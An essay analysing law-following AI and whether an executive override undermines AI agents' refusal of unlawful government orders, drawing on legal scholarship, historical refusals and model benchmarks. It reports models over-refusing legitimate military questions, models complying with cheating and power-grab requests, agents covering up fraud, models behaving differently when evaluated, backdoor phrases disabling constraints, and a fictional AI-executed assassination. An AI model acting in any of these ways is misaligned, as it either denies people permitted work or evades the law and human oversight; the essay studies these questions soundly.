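# Whether a government override power defeats law-following AI as a check on executive lawlessness

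## What law-following AI is and how it is meant to restrain officials

Law-following AI is a proposal that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when their principal, the person or body they act for, orders them to. Agents are systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, rather than only producing text or images as a chatbot does. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, *Fordham Law Review*, 2025) makes the case in detail. It considers agents that "can do anything a human can do in front of a computer" as well as an expert would, and it argues most strongly for applying the proposal to agents that take over the work of government officials. Such an agent might apply for warrants, bring charges, read tax records, decide who receives benefits, fly drones or pass orders to soldiers. These powers invite abuse, and the law currently restrains them largely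 by binding the people who use them.

### The law-following agent and the henchman

A law-following AI agent will not carry out an illegal order, and it will not use illegal means to carry out a lawful one. If an official tells it to find out who leaked a document, it may search the department's own records but may not break into a journalist's phone. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), the record of a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, gives this two-part definition. It also uses "law-following AI" to mean the policy of requiring such agents by statute in certain settings.

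O'Keefe and his co-authors do not ask AI agents to obey every law perfectly. They care most about the central parts of constitutional and criminal law and about basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), and they would let an agent run some legal risk where the law is unclear. Earlier legal scholars tended to imagine programmers translating statutes into code for a law-abiding machine. Language models can already read statutes and judgments in ordinary prose, so O'Keefe and his co-authors instead expect an agent to find the relevant law, reason about it and consult a human lawyer in hard cases. Because the law places duties on persons and an AI agent is not a person, they would create a new category, the "legal actor", which bears duties but does not necessarily have any rights. They think that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it, and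 could retract its blade, the law could reasonably require it to do so.

O'Keefe and colleagues contrast this agent with what they call an AI henchman, which is loyal to its principal and willing to break the law on the principal's behalf. The law-following agent is also loyal, and the two would behave alike most of the time. A good henchman avoids pointless crimes because getting caught would hurt its principal, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. It breaks the law when its principal's potential gain outweighs the risk. They compare the henchman to what the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes called the "bad man", a person who studies the law only to predict what will happen to him if he breaks it. They model the law-following agent on a person the philosopher H.L.A. Hart described, who accepts a rule as a guide to his own conduct. They acknowledge that it is disputed whether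 software can accept a rule in Hart's sense, but they need only an agent that behaves as such a person would.

A third kind of agent simply does what its principal intends. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act within limits humans set, call this "intent-alignment", and most of their work aims at it. An intent-aligned agent is exactly as lawful as its principal. An upright principal gets lawful conduct from it, and a principal who wants a henchman gets a henchman. So the henchman need not come from a technical failure; it is what technical success produces in the wrong hands. (Success is not assured either. Developers do not yet know how to guarantee that an agent will keep to its principal's intentions, and a legal constraint faces the same difficulty.)

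A law-following AI agent is loyal to its principal but pursues the principal's aims only within the law. Developers could instead constrain the agent with ethical values they choose themselves. O'Keefe and colleagues think law is the better constraint because elected legislatures make it, its sources are widely agreed, and courts exist to settle disputes about what it means. This choice matters a great deal for government, because whoever can change the law, or has the last word on what it means, can change what the agent will refuse to do.

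### Why obedient agents would remove a check on government

The argument about government begins with the fact that governments act only through human beings. No president can personally search ten thousand homes or jail the opposition. Constitutional design takes advantage of this dependence on other people. It divides power among branches that can block one another, requires soldiers to disobey some unlawful orders, and gives civil servants a right to refuse them, though the extent of that right is uncertain. An elected leader who wanted to become a dictator would need the cooperation of the army, the police, the security services and the bureaucracy, and any of them might refuse. Workers outside government can also resist, which makes seizing power less profitable in an economy that depends on them.

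Subordinates have their own reasons to refuse illegal orders. Federal criminal law punishes officials who wilfully deprive people of their constitutional rights, in the worst cases with death, and the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith has described the threat of prosecuting subordinates as a very powerful check on the executive branch. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, add that subordinates may be prosecuted under the next president, whom the current one does not control. They also point out that the law protects employees from punishment at work for refusing illegal orders, and that people bring moral and political commitments to the job. How often people refuse is an empirical question, but the argument requires only that they sometimes do and that a leader planning something illegal has to take that into account.

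An AI henchman has neither the fear of punishment nor the conscience that might lead a human official to refuse an unlawful order. No court can imprison it, and it has no reputation or career to lose. Its only reason to obey the law is that breaking it might get its principal into trouble, and that reason disappears if the principal has immunity or is confident that nobody will find out. A leader who replaces human staff with such agents therefore removes the people who might have said no, and could do so through purchasing decisions alone, without announcing any change in policy.

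Human staff do more to restrain officials than refuse unlawful orders. In a 2026 essay, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter note that the public learned of the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because employees or officers spoke up. An AI system built to keep government secrets will not go to the press. AI agents can also finish an unlawful operation before a judge can forbid it, and can work online without revealing that they belong to the government.

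The danger also arises outside a coup. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, imagine henchmen at the tax authority who choose political opponents for audit and leave no record of that decision. Without a record, the victims would struggle to show that the government had punished them for their opinions.

O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that if neither fear nor conscience will make an AI agent refuse, its developers must build the refusal in. They draw on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's idea that regulators can shape conduct through the design of things as well as through penalties. A speed bump, for example, slows even a driver who does not fear fines. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose that Congress fund agencies' AI agents on the condition that an agency prove, by a specified test, that an agent follows the law before using it. Keeping AI agents out of government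 altogether would be simpler. O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position on that option, but they doubt it is wise because the public would lose cheaper and better administration, the government may need AI agents to supervise other AI systems, and foreign rivals might not hold back.

The premise that government AI agents will be henchmen unless the law says otherwise deserves some caution. The article reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already instruct their models to stay within the law, so an agency that bought an ordinary commercial product might get an agent with some tendency to refuse unlawful orders. But the companies can withdraw those instructions, and a government is a customer with unusual leverage. The article also leaves unclear how well the models follow them. The argument needs only the narrower claim that nothing in the technology guarantees refusal and that a government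 that wants obedience has good reason to ask for it.

### Why lawsuits and prosecutions are a weak restraint

The law usually responds to official wrongdoing by punishing it or awarding damages afterwards. This approach might work tolerably well for private companies that use AI agents, though participants at the Cambridge workshop disagreed about whether it would. It was already a weak check on governments long before AI.

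Several doctrines protect officials from suits by people they injure. Qualified immunity shields officials from damages unless they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established. In most civil suits over a federal employee's work, a statute makes the United States the defendant instead of the employee, and the Supreme Court has sharply limited suits against federal officers directly under the Constitution. When a claim against a police officer succeeds, the employer nearly always pays (indemnification). Damages therefore come out of public funds, and the senior officials who set policy lose nothing personally, as Lawfare's record of the workshop notes. Criminal law is stricter in principle, but a president can pardon subordinates for federal crimes. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court also held that a president has absolute immunity from prosecution for acts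 within the office's exclusive constitutional powers.

Replacing a human official with an AI agent can remove the liability that remains. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate this with a state prisoner who must take a medicine every day for a month to save his eyesight. After he is rude to a guard, the warden makes an example of him by forging a note from the prison doctor that tells the pharmacist to stop the doses. The prisoner's lawyer cannot return his call until the next day, and his sight is permanently damaged. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him under Section 1983, the federal statute on violations of constitutional rights by state officials, and the state will probably pay the award. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner cannot sue it, because Section 1983 applies only to a "person". The state has nothing to indemnify, because no official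 is liable. The medical staff are not liable either, because the agent deceived them, and the state's own immunity blocks a direct claim, so nobody has to answer for the injury.

The example relies on two favourable assumptions, that the state has near-total immunity (the article's model is Alabama) and that no human superior ordered the forgery. Legislatures could also close the gap, and the authors suggest that Congress might let victims of government henchmen sue the United States without the usual immunities. Still, few participants at the workshop disputed that liability will deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials. Their agreement is some evidence for the claim, though the Institute for Law & AI, where O'Keefe and Winter work, hosted the event.

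Better remedies would not answer O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's objection that it is wrong for public servants to treat breaking the law as an option so long as they accept the penalty. Officials owe it to the public to refuse an illegal order when it is given. Courts reflect this when they prefer to remedy constitutional violations with injunctions, which forbid the conduct, rather than with damages. Compensation also cannot remedy the harm done to some victims.

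### President Palmer's order

The article illustrates the danger with a short story, "Cyber SEAL Team Six", set in 2032. President Palmer is running for re-election against Senator Stephens, whose running mate is Representative Rivera. Stephens leads in new polls of several swing states, but Palmer does much better when pollsters match her against Rivera. She decides to get Rivera to replace Stephens by any means necessary.

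Palmer's armed forces still have many human officers, but she also has many AI military advisers, some of which can send her orders directly down the chain of command. This channel is meant to keep a president in control of the forces if she cannot reach the secretary of defense in a crisis. AI agents handle cyber operations throughout the military, and one team, Cyber SEAL Team Six, specialises in the most dangerous and sensitive work. Palmer secretly orders this team, through an AI adviser, to assassinate Stephens.

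The agents look up the senator's travel plans and find that on Tuesday a self-driving bus will take him across the Mackinac Bridge, between campaign events in northern Michigan. To hide their identity while hacking the bus, they send their communications through several layers of anonymous relays and imitate the coding style of well-known foreign hackers. On Tuesday they gain control of the bus and steer it off the bridge, killing everyone on board.

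The plot adapts a hypothetical from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in the *Trump* case, in which a president orders the navy's SEAL Team Six to kill a political rival. Lawyers dispute whether the ruling would give such a president immunity. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the president in the story need only believe in the immunity strongly enough to take the chance. The order is illegal either way. It is murder under military law and an attack on a civilian under the law of war, and a human soldier who received it would have a duty to disobey.

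In the story, nobody with that duty ever receives the order. It passes from Palmer to an AI adviser to an AI team, along a route designed for emergencies, and no other human has to agree. If the agents were law-following, the adviser would refuse to pass the order on, or the team would refuse to carry it out, and Stephens would live.

### Who may lift the constraint

Palmer would then have a strong motive to get around the refusal. She might claim an override, a power to make an AI agent do something its legal constraint would otherwise make it refuse. Or she might seek an authorization, a legal act such as a warrant or a statute that makes conduct lawful, so that a law-following agent has no ground to refuse it. The restraint on government that the proposal promises depends on whether such powers exist and who controls them.

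O'Keefe and colleagues do not settle this. Their article ends with ten questions for further research, and several come close, but none is about who, if anyone, may suspend the constraint itself. They ask how rigorously an agent must follow the law, and suspect that it should sometimes be able to take an action it predicts may be unlawful. They ask whether a duty to refuse would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. They also ask how to avoid concentrating power. They worry that if a single district court could change the interpretation of law for every law-following agent at once, one judge's legal philosophy would spread through the whole government, and they suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country.

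In other writings, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan warn of a "backdoor", such as a secret phrase that lets a user switch off the legal constraint, and treat it as a defect that testers must rule out. Their warning covers a hidden override but not one that a statute or contract openly grants to the president. In May 2026, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter still listed as an open question how far military AI should have constraints that commanders cannot easily override. It is therefore unresolved whether the check on Palmer survives if she, or an official she can dismiss, may suspend the constraint, and whether it survives if only a court or legislature can authorize the exception.

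## How often people and AI systems refuse unlawful orders

In the story of President Palmer, one refusal by an AI agent would have saved Senator Stephens. An override removes a check only if agents would otherwise refuse unlawful orders. The record of human refusals in government gives a rough idea of the check that an obedient AI workforce would remove, and recent experiments show how AI models respond to comparable requests.

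### Refusals at the Justice Department

On 20 October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate burglary and its cover-up. Cox had insisted on obtaining tape recordings of Nixon's conversations. Richardson had promised the Senate he would protect Cox's independence, and he resigned rather than obey. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his post that evening. Solicitor General Robert Bork, who was next in line, believed the president was entitled to give the order and dismissed Cox. The press named the episode the Saturday Night Massacre.

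The two refusals therefore did not stop the order, but they made it very damaging to Nixon. The public outcry forced him to give up some of the tapes and accept a new special prosecutor, and he resigned the following August. Less than a month after the dismissal, a federal district judge ruled that it had violated the department's own regulations.

A threat to resign was more effective in January 2021. President Donald Trump wanted the Justice Department to support his claim that fraud had cost him the 2020 election. Jeffrey Clark, a senior official there, drafted a letter telling Georgia's leaders that the department had significant concerns about the vote and urging them to call the state legislature into session. The acting attorney general, Jeffrey Rosen, and his deputy, Richard Donoghue, refused to sign it because their investigators had found no fraud that could have changed the result.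 Trump considered giving Rosen's job to Clark. In the Oval Office on 3 January, senior officials told him they would resign if he did, and that the rest of the department's leadership would follow. Trump kept Rosen, and nobody sent the letter.

The refusals of 2025 look more like those of 1973. In February the Justice Department's leaders told federal prosecutors in Manhattan to drop corruption charges against Eric Adams, the mayor of New York. Danielle Sassoon, the acting US attorney, resigned instead because she believed the government was trading the dismissal for Adams's help with immigration enforcement. The department and Adams's lawyers denied this. Several other prosecutors also resigned. Within days the department found a lawyer willing to sign the request to drop the charges, and in April a judge dismissed the case. That month the department fired Erez Reuveni, one of its immigration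 lawyers, who had admitted in court that the government had deported a man by mistake. By his own account, he had then refused to sign a brief calling the man a terrorist.

In September 2025 Erik Siebert, the US attorney in eastern Virginia, left under pressure after his office doubted it had enough evidence to charge two of Trump's opponents. Lindsey Halligan, a White House aide with no experience as a prosecutor, replaced him and within days obtained an indictment of the former FBI director James Comey, a Trump critic. In November a judge dismissed the indictment, ruling that Halligan's appointment was unlawful, and the Justice Department appealed.

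Few of these orders were as plainly illegal as Palmer's, and lawyers still argue about some of them. They are also a poor sample for estimating how often officials refuse, because officials who quietly obey seldom make the news. But they suggest that refusal is more likely to stop an order that needs many people than one that needs a single signature. Suppose each official would carry out an illegal order with a probability of 40%, independently of the others. If the order needs only one signature and the president can ask three people in turn, the chance that somebody signs is 78%. If it needs ten people to act together, the chance that all ten comply is about one in 10,000. Real officials influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but the contrast would remain. Nixon needed only one signature, whereas Trump in 2021 needed a department that could still function after its leaders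 had left.

### The soldier's duty to disobey

Soldiers have the clearest legal duty to refuse. American military law punishes disobedience only if the order was lawful, but it presumes that orders are lawful, so a soldier who disobeys risks being wrong. The presumption does not apply to a patently illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime. A soldier who carries out an illegal order cannot use obedience as a defense if he knew the order was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. German law is more direct and forbids soldiers to follow an order if doing so would be a crime.

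The leading American case on unlawful orders concerns the massacre at My Lai in 1968, when US troops killed several hundred Vietnamese villagers. A court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering 22 of them. He said his captain had ordered the killings, but the military appeals court held that any ordinary person would have known such an order was illegal. Some of Calley's men refused to shoot, but others obeyed, which suggests that the duty to disobey unlawful orders may do little to stop a crime as it happens.

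The law discourages soldiers from refusing doubtful orders. A soldier who refuses a lawful order can face a court-martial, while one who obeys an unlawful order usually has a defence unless the illegality was obvious. A cautious soldier therefore obeys unless the order is plainly unlawful. Few orders look plainly unlawful from the bottom of a chain of command, because the soldier may not see the intelligence behind a strike or the legal advice that supports it. If Palmer had told a pilot that Stephens's bus carried terrorists, the pilot would have had few ways to check.

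Even a reminder of this duty can be contentious. In November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress, all with military or intelligence backgrounds, released a video telling service members, "You must refuse illegal orders." They didn't name any orders, but the video appeared amid criticism of National Guard deployments in American cities and lethal strikes on suspected drug boats. Trump accused them of "SEDITIOUS BEHAVIOR, punishable by DEATH!", according to Law&Crime's *Astounded judges force DOJ lawyer to concede that Sen. Kelly never said*. A federal prosecutor opened a criminal investigation, but grand jurors refused to indict the lawmakers.

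In January 2026, before the grand jurors' decision, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain, and began proceedings that could reduce his rank and pension. A district judge blocked the punishment in February, ruling that it probably violated Kelly's freedom of speech. At a hearing in May, one appeal judge pointed out that the navy's academy teaches the duty to refuse illegal orders, according to Reason's *D.C. Circuit Seems Disinclined To Let Pete Hegseth Punish a Senator* (2026). The government's lawyer conceded that Kelly had never told anyone to disobey lawful orders, but argued that his conduct as a whole encouraged it. The Spokesman-Review's *US appeals court weighs Pentagon bid to punish Senator Mark Kelly* reports that the lawyer also argued that retired officers remain part of the armed forces and can influence serving members.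 In mid-September the district judge's order still stood and the appeal was pending, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026).

Kelly's victory may not help people still in uniform, because it depended on his being retired. In *Parker v. Levy* (1974) the Supreme Court upheld the imprisonment of a serving army doctor who had publicly urged soldiers to disobey deployment orders during the Vietnam War.

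The libertarian columnist Tuccille (2025) criticized the video without siding with the administration. In *Some Democrats Urge the Military To 'Refuse Illegal Orders'*, he called its advice accurate but doubted that the six would welcome it if tax collectors and firearms agents followed it under a Democratic president. He argued that the legality of an order is often a matter of interpretation. He also quoted Philip Breedlove, a retired general, who agreed that officers need not carry out illegal orders but said he had seen no recent order that justified the video.

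Tuccille's objection points to a real weakness in refusal as a check. The duty to refuse illegal orders does not give a soldier a quick and trusted way to find out whether an order is illegal. People may judge by their politics instead, and an AI agent may judge by whatever its developer or its government customer has taught it.

### What people and language models did with dishonest instructions

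The most direct comparison between human and machine obedience comes from a psychology study, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 390 people as principals, who wrote instructions for an agent, and 975 as human agents, who were paid to follow them. They also gave the instructions to language models. In one task, the agent reported the results of ten die rolls, and the principal earned from one cent for each reported one to six cents for each reported six. An instruction to report a six every time counted as a request for full cheating.

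A second task imitated tax evasion. Principals earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income. A 35% tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross, so full cheating meant declaring nothing.

Across the two tasks, human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) complied with about 95% of them in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task. Differences in wording did not explain the gap, because the models still complied far more often when the researchers gave them instructions written for people and gave people instructions written for models.

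The researchers also tried to stop the cheating with warnings. The most effective was an explicit prohibition on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the principal's own message. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, mostly stopped cheating after any of the warnings. The other three mostly continued, despite general reminders about honesty, until they received the explicit prohibition.

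These percentages cannot be applied to a ministry. The participants were strangers playing for cents, whereas an official may lose a career by refusing or face prison for complying. The task tested honesty, and only the second version resembled a crime. All four models date from 2024 or earlier. The experiment still supports the premise of O'Keefe and his co-authors that people will sometimes refuse even when doing so hurts them, and that a model without specific instructions may not refuse.

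Köbis and colleagues also found that people were less honest when they could delegate a task by setting a goal. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported die rolls themselves, but only about 15% chose full accuracy when they could delegate the reporting by setting a dial anywhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The researchers attribute the difference to deniability, since a person who sets a goal does not have to spell out the cheating. A minister who tells an AI agent to cut benefit spending by a tenth, and does not ask how, would have the same deniability. A test that uses only explicit orders to break the law will therefore miss illegal means that an agent chooses for itself.

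### Requests to seize power and suppress dissent

Newer tests come closer to the conduct that law-following AI is meant to prevent. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, put 576 requests about gaining or removing power to 24 American and Chinese models. The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of requests to take power away from somebody without gaining any, and 23.6% of requests to gain power by taking it from another party. The last rate rose with the number of people who stood to lose power, from 13.8% for an individual to 41.3% for a whole society.

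Refusal rates varied widely between models. One refused 1.0% of all the power-related requests and another refused 35.1%, so the choice of supplier could matter a great deal. The odds that a model would refuse to help with a power grab roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent. Models may therefore be somewhat more likely to refuse instructions from other AI systems, which is relevant to Palmer's plan because her order reached the cyber team through an AI adviser. However, the requests did not come through an official chain of command.

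PowerBench does not measure obedience to illegal orders. None of its requests specifies a method, and many of the aims could be lawful, such as displacing a superior at work. A law-following agent should help with lawful aims, so a low refusal rate is not necessarily a fault. The models also answered single messages with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and partial help after a warning counted as compliance.

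Results are mixed when requests state the abuse openly. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) includes 18 prompts about disinformation and censorship, such as voter suppression and government propaganda. ChatGPT complied with 44.4% of them, the lowest rate of any category in the study. When asked about a government tool for suppressing protest, it said that it could not help and then described how such a system would work. A scoring method that checked only for refusal wording would have counted that answer as a refusal. With so few prompts, the compliance rate could easily change in a larger test.

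Agents may also break the law without a direct order. *I must delete the evidence* examines agents working for a company whose interests conflict with the law. The 2026 study found that some agents covered up fraud and violent crime, which its researchers regard as a gap in the models' training. Earlier tests mostly measured whether an agent would turn against its company. For a government, the more worrying possibility is an agent that breaks the law to protect its department.

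### Refusing lawful requests

A high rate of refusing unlawful orders is good evidence that a model respects the law only if the model also carries out lawful ones. Some models refuse military requests almost indiscriminately. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions that soldiers might legitimately ask, written by US Army veterans. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 98.2% of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 95.2%. DeepSeek R1 answered the most, at 66.7%.

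The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so these rates overstate how often models would refuse a soldier in ordinary work. The researchers also work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and benefits from the conclusion that general models are unsuitable. Even so, the range of results shows that models can differ sharply in how they respond to the same lawful question.

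By contrast, models rarely refused questions about the rules themselves. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test on military rules, even the model that refused most often declined only 1.7% of the questions. The refusals were concentrated in serious matters, such as when troops may open fire or how they must treat detainees. Soldiers need correct answers most urgently in these cases, and a refusal to answer could itself lead to a violation.

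*WARBENCH* (2026), which tests models on military decisions, found no relation between how often a model refused and how well it complied with its legal constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1% of scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 10.3%. No model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet region, although the violence there was as severe as elsewhere. The models seem to have refused more in response to cues in the text, such as the place named, than because of the law that applied.

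Models also seem to defend rules even when the rules don't deserve it. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked models to help users get around rules that were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or allowed a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of the requests. In most cases (57.5%) they discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience, but they still tended to refuse.

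Refusing to help people get around a bad law is partly the right behaviour for a law-following agent, because a bad law is still a law until somebody changes it. But some rules come from an authority that had no power to make them. If a president issued an unlawful decree and an AI agent refused to help people get around it, the agent would be enforcing the president's lawlessness while appearing to respect the law. The agent therefore needs to be able to distinguish valid rules from those that only look official.

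### How accurately models judge what is legal

Models have become much better at legal questions. According to workshop proceedings published by Lawfare, GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a standard set of legal reasoning tasks. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. On the rules questions in *ARMOR 2025*, average accuracy ranged from 81.1% for a small Mistral model to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0.

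An accuracy of 95% is high for an exam but hard to interpret for an agent that handles thousands of orders. If errors occurred at the same rate in daily work, an agent deciding 1,000 legal questions would get about 50 wrong. Some errors would block lawful work and others would permit violations, and the overall accuracy does not show how many of each to expect. Hard cases also arise more often in some offices than in others.

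In *WARBENCH*, disproportionate force accounted for 38% of the violations, attacks on protected sites for 27% and indiscriminate attacks on civilians for 19%. Advanced models caught gross errors but sometimes misjudged proportionality when several military aims competed. Proportionality requires a commander to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and lawyers often disagree about the result.

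Legal benchmarks also have limits. Participants in the Cambridge workshop noted that law differs between jurisdictions, that even briefs from the largest firms contain errors, and that judges often omit part of their real reasoning from their opinions. How good a legal memorandum is also depends partly on taste. The most useful skill for a law-following agent may be predicting what a court would decide about a proposed action, which is different from writing a good exam answer.

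A more encouraging finding in the proceedings is that language models often judge whether conduct was reasonable much as ordinary people do. Human jurors deciding whether somebody was negligent give more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost and benefit, and the models do too. Military law's standard is what a person of ordinary sense would recognise as illegal, so a model with similar intuitions might identify the plainest cases well. But in a test an examiner supplies the facts, while in government the person giving the order often controls them. Better legal reasoning would not have helped an agent that believed a false claim that Stephens was a terrorist.

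### What the tests can predict about agents in government

There is little field experience to compare with these experiments. O'Keefe and colleagues observed in May 2026 that AI had yet to transform the work of the executive branch. The experiments show that current training can lead models to refuse some blatantly unlawful requests, but that refusal depends heavily on the model and the wording. They do not establish how often an agent with access to government databases, working for weeks under official instructions, would refuse an order that its superiors called lawful.

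Many of the tests present the whole request in one message, but an official could divide an operation into steps that each look harmless. One agent might compile a senator's travel plans for a security review, and another might look for faults in self-driving bus software. Human staff can be kept ignorant in the same way, but they talk to colleagues and read the news, and may later work out what they helped to do.

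An AI agent may also obey the law while it is being evaluated and behave differently once supervision weakens. Hernandez Delgado (2025) warns of this "performative compliance" in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, citing experiments in which models recognised that they were under evaluation and adjusted their conduct. She therefore recommends monitoring agents after deployment as well as testing them beforehand. Inside a government, however, the department under suspicion might do the monitoring itself.

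In the experiment by Köbis and colleagues, the most effective safeguard tested was an explicit prohibition attached to the principal's message. A developer could attach such a prohibition automatically, but a government running its own copy of a model could leave it out.

Using copies of one model also weakens the protection that comes from needing several officials to cooperate. Ten officials have different consciences, careers and fears, so a plan that needs all ten can fail because one refuses. Ten copies of the same model, given the same instructions, are likely to make the same decision. This helps if the model reliably refuses, because the president cannot keep asking until one complies, as Nixon did when he got Robert Bork to fire the Watergate special prosecutor. But if some wording or setting makes the model comply, the same method will probably work on every copy.

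## What an override does when the executive holds it

Suppose developers fix these faults, so that every copy of an agent reliably refuses unlawful orders. A president who wants an unlawful act done must then either change the law through an authorization or change the agent through an override.

### Changing the law and changing the agent

If a judge issues a valid warrant to search a journalist's phone, the search becomes lawful for both a human detective and an AI agent. An override changes only what the AI will do, so the search remains illegal. The journalist can still sue, a court can still forbid the search, and a human detective given the same order should still refuse it. A document is an authorization rather than an override if it would free an honest and well-informed officer to comply.

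Congress could pass a statute that lets the president release AI agents from their legal constraints, or one that makes the underlying conduct lawful, as long as the Constitution doesn't forbid that conduct. If it did only the first, murder would remain a crime, because a rule about software does not amend the criminal code.

Agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others (their "principals"), has no equivalent of an override. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a human agent's duty to obey covers only lawful instructions, and that an agent who breaks the law is personally liable even if the principal ordered it. A principal also cannot authorize an agent to do what the principal could not lawfully do. An official with an override would therefore have a power over AI agents that no employer has over staff.

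If an agent judges the law correctly, it will carry out lawful orders anyway, so an override matters only for unlawful ones. Lawful orders cover much of what a determined president might want. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, imagines a president who directs the Department of Homeland Security to build one system that finds every visa overstay in the country and starts enforcement proceedings against each person. He argues that the Constitution may well allow this, harsh as it would be, because Congress wrote the immigration laws and the president would only be enforcing them. If he is right, a law-following agent would carry out the order without an override.

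Agents will sometimes wrongly refuse lawful orders, and an override would also let officials correct those mistakes, which could easily outnumber the justified refusals. If an agent received 10,000 orders, ten of them unlawful, and refused nine of those ten along with 1% of the lawful ones, it would refuse about 109 orders, about 100 of them wrongly. Officials who mostly saw wrongful refusals would regard the override as a way to correct mistakes, and they would usually be right.

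But officials can correct most mistakes without an override. They can give the agent a fact it lacked or point it to the statute it missed, and it can then reconsider. If it still refuses, a human official can perform the act personally and answer for it, which restores the human check that automation removed. This takes time, which some military and cyber operations may not allow. An override limited to mistakes would avoid the delay, but somebody has to decide whether the agent was mistaken, and the limit has no effect if that person also gave the order.

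### Why immunity and pardons do not make an order lawful

In *Trump v. United States*, the Supreme Court granted presidents absolute immunity for acts within their exclusive powers, at least presumptive immunity for other official acts, and no immunity for unofficial acts. Immunity prevents the president's prosecution, but it does not repeal the law the president broke or protect the people who carried out the order. President Palmer's order would therefore still be unlawful, and a law-following agent would still have to refuse it.

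The line is less clear for the president's exclusive powers. The majority reasoned that Congress may not regulate how a president uses them, which suggests that some criminal statutes do not apply to such acts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing separately, preferred to treat the president's protection largely as a constitutional objection to applying a particular statute. On that view, an agent asked to draft papers for a corrupt dismissal might have no valid law to cite in refusing. It is much harder to argue that command of the armed forces includes a power to murder a rival.

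A pardon does not make an act lawful either. In *Ex parte Garland* (1866) the Supreme Court said a president may pardon an offence at any time after it is committed, so Palmer could not use a pardon to authorise a future crime. A pardon also covers only federal offences, so Michigan, where Stephens died, could still try to prosecute anyone who helped to kill him.

Palmer could, however, promise a pardon in advance. That might persuade a human subordinate by removing the fear of federal prison, but it should make no difference to a law-following agent, which does not refuse out of fear. O'Keefe and colleagues make the same point in discussing how to design such an agent. It might work out what is legal by predicting how a court would rule, but they would not let it count on bribing the judge, hiding evidence or persuading the president to pardon it, because none of these affects whether the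 conduct is legal.

A law-following agent also should not treat a president's immunity as permission to break the law. An agent trained to predict whether anybody would be punished would make that mistake. Like Holmes's bad man, it would care about the law only for its penalties, and the president would not need an override to make it act illegally.

### The argument against an executive-held override

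The case that an override in executive hands defeats the check can be set out in four premises and a conclusion.

1. Law-following AI restrains the executive because agents refuse its unlawful orders.
2. An override makes an agent carry out an act that it would otherwise refuse.
3. An official at the top of the executive who wants an unlawful act done either holds the override or can replace the person who does.
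4. Nothing else will reliably stop the act or deter the official.
5. Therefore that official can get unlawful acts done much as if the agents were henchmen.

If a statute lets the president override the legal constraints on military AI, the refusals in Palmer's case do not prevent the killing. Palmer tells her adviser to pass on the order to kill Stephens, and the adviser refuses. She invokes the override, and the adviser sends the order. Cyber SEAL Team Six also refuses, so she extends the override to the team, and on Tuesday it kills Stephens by sending the bus off the bridge. The two refusals delay her by perhaps a minute, and no other person has to agree. If the statute gives the override to the secretary of defense instead, she needs one person's consent, and she can dismiss a secretary who withholds it.

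The second premise is true by definition, but the others can be challenged. Law-following agents also refuse unlawful orders from junior officials and avoid illegal means without being told to. An executive-held override therefore keeps much of the proposal's value, but it removes the protection that matters most against a would-be dictator.

The premise about control depends on the law of appointment and dismissal. The claim that nothing else will deter the official depends on what the override covers and who learns of its use. Palmer is safe because her override has no limits and nobody learns that she has used it. The argument succeeds against an override of that kind, but it needs more support to apply to every power an executive might hold over an AI agent.

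### Excluding some crimes or targets

A legislature could, for example, exclude from the override core crimes such as murder, torture and election fraud, or any operation against people inside the country. Either exclusion would cover Palmer's order, so the agents would keep refusing it no matter what she said.

The exclusion works only if the agent applies it. If Palmer may certify that Stephens is a foreign agent, or that the bus carries terrorists, she can remove him from the protected class with a false statement. The agent must therefore be free to judge the facts for itself and treat the certificate as one piece of evidence, though it may still be deceived.

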